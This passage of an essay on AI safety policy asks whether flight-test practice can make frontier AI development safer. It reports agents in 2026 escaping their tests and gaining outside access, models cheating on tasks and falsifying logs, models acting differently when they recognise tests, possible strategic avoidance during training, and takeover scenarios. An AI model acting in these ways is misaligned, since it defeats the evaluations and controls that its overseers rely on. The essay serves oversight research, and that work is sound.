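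In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department then used export controls against Anthropic, and the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. It was unusual for a licensing system because the government stopped Anthropic's models after their release, and companies had no published threshold for judging in advance what would be acceptable.

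Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the market. This power less clearly covers a model that a company uses only internally.

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

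Lifland supports the power to block but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He also prefers capping the computing power used for AI research to blocking models that reach a threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei's plan would require regulators to decide whether a particular model was safe, which a cap would not. Lifland expects those decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them.

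## Whether AI capability can be raised like a flight envelope

In *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023), flight tester Michael O'Connor suggested that AI developers borrow methods from flight testers, who have spent more than a century learning to assess risks before taking them. He argued that developers should write standards that account for the human user, test systems on realistic tasks, and then expand the envelope from the conditions they understand best. An AI system's envelope would cover the situations in which people may use it and the behaviour they will accept from it in those situations. Software limiters could enforce these bounds, or at least warn an operator when the system crosses one.

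O'Connor, a former Air Force flight-test engineer who had moved to the Space Force, was cautious about the comparison. An AI system's envelope may have more dimensions than an aircraft's, and it may keep changing if the system keeps learning. The same input can produce different outputs for reasons that nobody can trace. O'Connor could not say whether AI is inherently hard to analyse or engineers just lack the right instruments and aviation's decades of experience. He also said that software companies tolerate more risk than flight testers because they can fix a program much faster than a prototype, and because AI failures had so far rarely killed anyone.

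### Learning from small failures

Developers can often see capability growing, since training loss and time horizons have followed fairly smooth trends. They can also find faults in weaker models, while those faults are still easy to fix. Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, went badly wrong in long conversations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as "normal technology" that the chatbot's developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Conversation length is easy to measure and limit, so a developer could raise the limit in steps, as a test crew does with speed.

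Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual adoption to serve much of the purpose of a test programme. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical jobs before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important.

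Self-driving cars developed in roughly this way. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next improvement. The game-playing program AlphaZero completed a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution was also good for business. Waymo expanded conservatively and pulled ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

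This argument assumes that the most consequential uses come last, but AI companies use their newest models for AI research before releasing them. In 2026, some agents got into outside systems during internal tests, before customers had a chance to adopt these AI systems gradually. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer who has written a book on validating such systems, told Stanford (2025) that aviation became safe through "baby steps" and some risk-taking, but that he worried people would come to depend on AI too early.

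### What to increase in steps

A flight-test crew knows that the loads on an aircraft will rise with airspeed. An AI model's general ability is a much poorer guide to its danger. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that writes persuasive emails. The same email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them, because the harm comes from how someone combines the email with other steps. Test scores can also be a misleading measure of useful ability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on a bar exam, but this was weak evidence of whether it could practise law.

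A developer can get around part of this problem by increasing what a system is allowed to do instead of what it is able to do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that would suit this approach. Let ρ be the most damage a single bad decision can cause, and k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it. A new fault can then do at most about ρ × k of damage before they correct it. If a customer-service agent can refund up to $50 and handles 2,000 requests between rounds of retraining, the most it can lose is $100,000. Its owner could raise the refund limit in small steps and know the worst case at each step.

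This works for refunds because software outside the model can enforce the limit. It works less well for an agent with internet access, because nobody can reliably estimate ρ if the agent might break into a hospital's computers. The measure is still useful there, since it shows that a developer can't grant this permission in small steps.

### Predicting the next step

Aircraft engineers calculate how a design should behave before anyone flies it, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what a model will do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they have no full specification to check it against. Sometimes they also have no known right answer, and can judge a model only by whether it does worse than the people or software it replaces.

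Predictions in aviation have also been wrong, as they were for the Space Shuttle's behavior in pitch. They were still useful because they helped engineers see when something was wrong. An AI developer could get the same benefit from a rough forecast, as long as it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

The lack of theory matters more after a forecast fails. The Shuttle's engineers could trace their error to the behaviour of hot air and test that explanation in a different gas. A developer whose model unexpectedly starts to cheat has more trouble working out why, which makes it hard to judge how wrong the next forecast may be. O'Connor is more hopeful because long effort and testing in medicine have produced insight into a system as complicated as the human body.

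### Whether trouble gives warning

Warning signs have often preceded trouble. The AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026 did little damage by most accounts, and developers responded. Anthropic, for example, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It cited uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A test pilot would recognise this as taking an unexpected result seriously, although many flight-test organisations would also have stopped testing until they could explain the result.

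Other systems have failed after good test results. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was meant to make.

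It is also unclear whether simple tests can warn of more complicated misbehaviour. *Scheming research*, a list of papers by the evaluation company Apollo Research, includes a note on whether tests of basic precursor abilities predict scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo labels it a negative result. Developers therefore can't treat a good score on the available tests as a margin of safety, though one negative result doesn't rule out better tests.

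### Retreat and containment

A pilot who slows down usually returns to conditions the aircraft has already survived. A developer can do something similar by switching users back to the previous model, much faster than an aircraft manufacturer can modify a fleet. But this works only while the developer controls every copy. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, once they have been published or stolen. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as leaking a database.

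Flight testers also choose places where a crash will endanger few people besides the crew. Buhl and colleagues propose something similar for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent would work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and do what would take a person one or two weeks. It would send back something like a research paper, and the developers would then reset the data centre.

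That arrangement would have contained most of the accidents of 2026, because they depended on internet access. But it can't show how an agent behaves with the access that customers want to give it. Wind tunnels have the same limitation, which aircraft engineers address by flying the aircraft. The equivalent step for an AI agent lets it reach the computers of strangers who, unlike the people aboard a test aircraft, haven't agreed to take part.

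### Software that changes after the test

An aircraft usually changes so little between its first flight and its hundredth that earlier test results still apply. An AI system may change much more. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build products on another company's model, which that company can update without telling them. Even if the model stays the same, new instructions or tools can change what it does.

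Part of the answer is to freeze the version that passed the tests. The FAA's roadmap for AI in aviation distinguishes "learned" AI, which has finished training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Engineers can retest a frozen model whenever they give it new tools. Retesting is slow and expensive, but aircraft also need it when they change, as the change to MCAS and the Electra's weakened engine mounts showed.

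Retraining is a bigger problem because, as with the X-62A's agents, it can affect any behaviour. In principle, every earlier test then needs repeating.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which could undermine every comparison between prediction and result. Aircraft do not pose this problem, because a wing flutters at the same speed whether or not anyone is recording it.

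Models can recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, the scores measure how well they can recognise tests, not how often they think about tests unprompted.

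Models sometimes think about tests unprompted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the training of OpenAI's o3. In tests of whether o3 would misbehave, the share of runs in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. This happened before any safety training, while o3 was learning to solve hard problems. A plausible reason is that working out how someone will grade an answer helps a model get a higher grade.

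Results from later in o3's training are harder to interpret. In one test that pushed the model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of runs to 2.7 per cent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight. Engineers would face a similar problem if a strain gauge on a wing stopped registering strain after a repair, because either the repair had worked or the gauge had failed.

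Developers can use tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unexpressed awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

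If models always behaved better in tests than in use, developers could add a safety margin, as engineers do when they know that a calculation is optimistic. Some evidence points that way. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that a model acted covertly more often when its awareness of being tested was removed, and less often when awareness was added.

But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse at OpenAI. They compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its behaviour substantially, and giving it a false purpose made its behaviour worse. A model that guesses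 the purpose wrongly may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

This may also explain a result that at first seems to contradict OpenAI's. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut this to 7 per cent. The same line had barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 per cent to 53. The line included what the test measured as well as the fact that it was a test, so the drop is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. But the result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

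Tests can still be useful when a model recognises them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities, so a model can have the first without the second. But developers would need to measure the effect of recognition for each new model, and outside evaluators are already having trouble. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

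### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think gradual testing will fail at the most important step. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* traces this prediction to their view that nobody knows how to make such a system's aims match human interests.

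Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that developers can safely experiment only on AI systems that couldn't overpower them. The first system that could overpower them will therefore be in a situation that no experiment has covered, and it may be able to tell that its situation has changed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a patient thief would return the ten dollars. If the developers are wrong about the AI system, he argues, nobody will survive to correct the mistake.

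His examples come mostly from spaceflight. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was an explosion of propellant vapours that had leaked into the fuel lines during the 11-month flight. NASA understood the physics, had flown earlier probes and could test parts on the ground, but no ground test fully reproduced those 11 months. Engineers could correct mistakes on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software from Earth. But in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, and no later correction could reach it.

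The best replies accept that there may be a first critical attempt but dispute how unprepared people will be for it. In passages that readers quoted beneath Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks writes that deceptive behaviour may appear in AI systems "before they are able to competently deceive us". Joe Carlsmith adds that developers might catch a system trying to take over and learn from the failed attempt. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied people could learn something from weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough.

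The value of incremental testing therefore depends largely on how alignment fails. A model that cheats on its tasks will probably do so while it is weak, when developers can study it, but one that hides its aims until it is powerful would produce reassuring test results until then. Models' ability to recognize tests makes the second case easier to imagine, though the observed examples mostly involve models trying to score well, which is far from planning to seize power.

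Narayanan and Kapoor question the premise that a more capable system will necessarily gain the power to overwhelm people. They would concentrate on limiting what AI systems can control. They also regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little evidence for its thesis. Lawfare's review makes the narrower criticism that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

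These are fair objections to the certainty in the book's title. They are less effective against the essay, whose argument requires only that irreversible failure be a serious possibility. Developers also cannot count on deciding how much power a system has, because some agents in 2026 obtained access that nobody had meant to give them.

One reader of the essay added that surviving the first critical step would not be enough if each more capable system posed a new one. With a constant 1 per cent risk per step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the risk at each step is instead 1 per cent divided by the step number, the chance is about 95 per cent. It still approaches zero over endless steps, but extremely slowly. Developers would thus need to become safer at least as fast as they take new steps, which is difficult if each step is also more dangerous than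 the last.

Earlier tests are still useful because they can reveal ordinary faults, improve the tools for inspecting models and show how reliable developers' predictions are. But the argument means that a long run of successful tests can't by itself justify the step to a system that could overpower its makers. NASA also took a step with the Shuttle that couldn't be split into smaller ones, but it had a much better theory and had left itself spare control power.

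### Supplying the missing parts

Developers could adopt one part of flight testing almost immediately by writing down what they expect before each test. For example, Fable 5.1 cheated 4 percentage points less when told that the benchmark measured behaviour, so a developer might have predicted a change of no more than 10 points for Fable 5.2. The actual change was 27 points. Under a flight-test rule, someone would have had to explain the difference before the company widened access. A prediction made after the test would be much less useful, because almost any result can seem reasonable in hindsight.

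Outside evaluators could check both the predictions and the results, but questioning the finished model isn't enough. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that tests for deception are becoming less useful as models learn to recognise them, so evaluators need access to models' internals. Apollo sells such evaluations and has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound, because an evaluator who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether the model recognised the test.

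A safety case would connect this evidence to a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which developers train the research agent through debates, with another AI system looking for flaws in its answers. The developers must then defend four claims: that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play, that debaters at that level make mistakes in only a small fraction of cases, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that the system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate. The fourth claim depends on the agent running in an offline data centre, so the case would not cover the same agent with internet access.

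Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. One unsolved problem is that a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that its developers never reinforce them. The sketch is still useful because it shows what developers would have to prove. Lee and colleagues also propose that developers update the case after each change to the model or its use, and that regulators or accredited outsiders check it.

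Someone must also be able to stop the process. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend automatic circuit breakers, like those that financial markets adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading seems to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. A circuit breaker suits dangers that software can measure, such as an agent deleting thousands of files. It won't catch a strange result whose meaning is unclear, so people also need the right to halt a test or a release. The Gulfstream G650's crew had that right but continued because colleagues had found an innocent explanation for the earlier rolls. A written prediction would make it harder to explain away a result, because a developer could require a halt whenever a result fell outside the predicted range, even if everyone thought they knew why.
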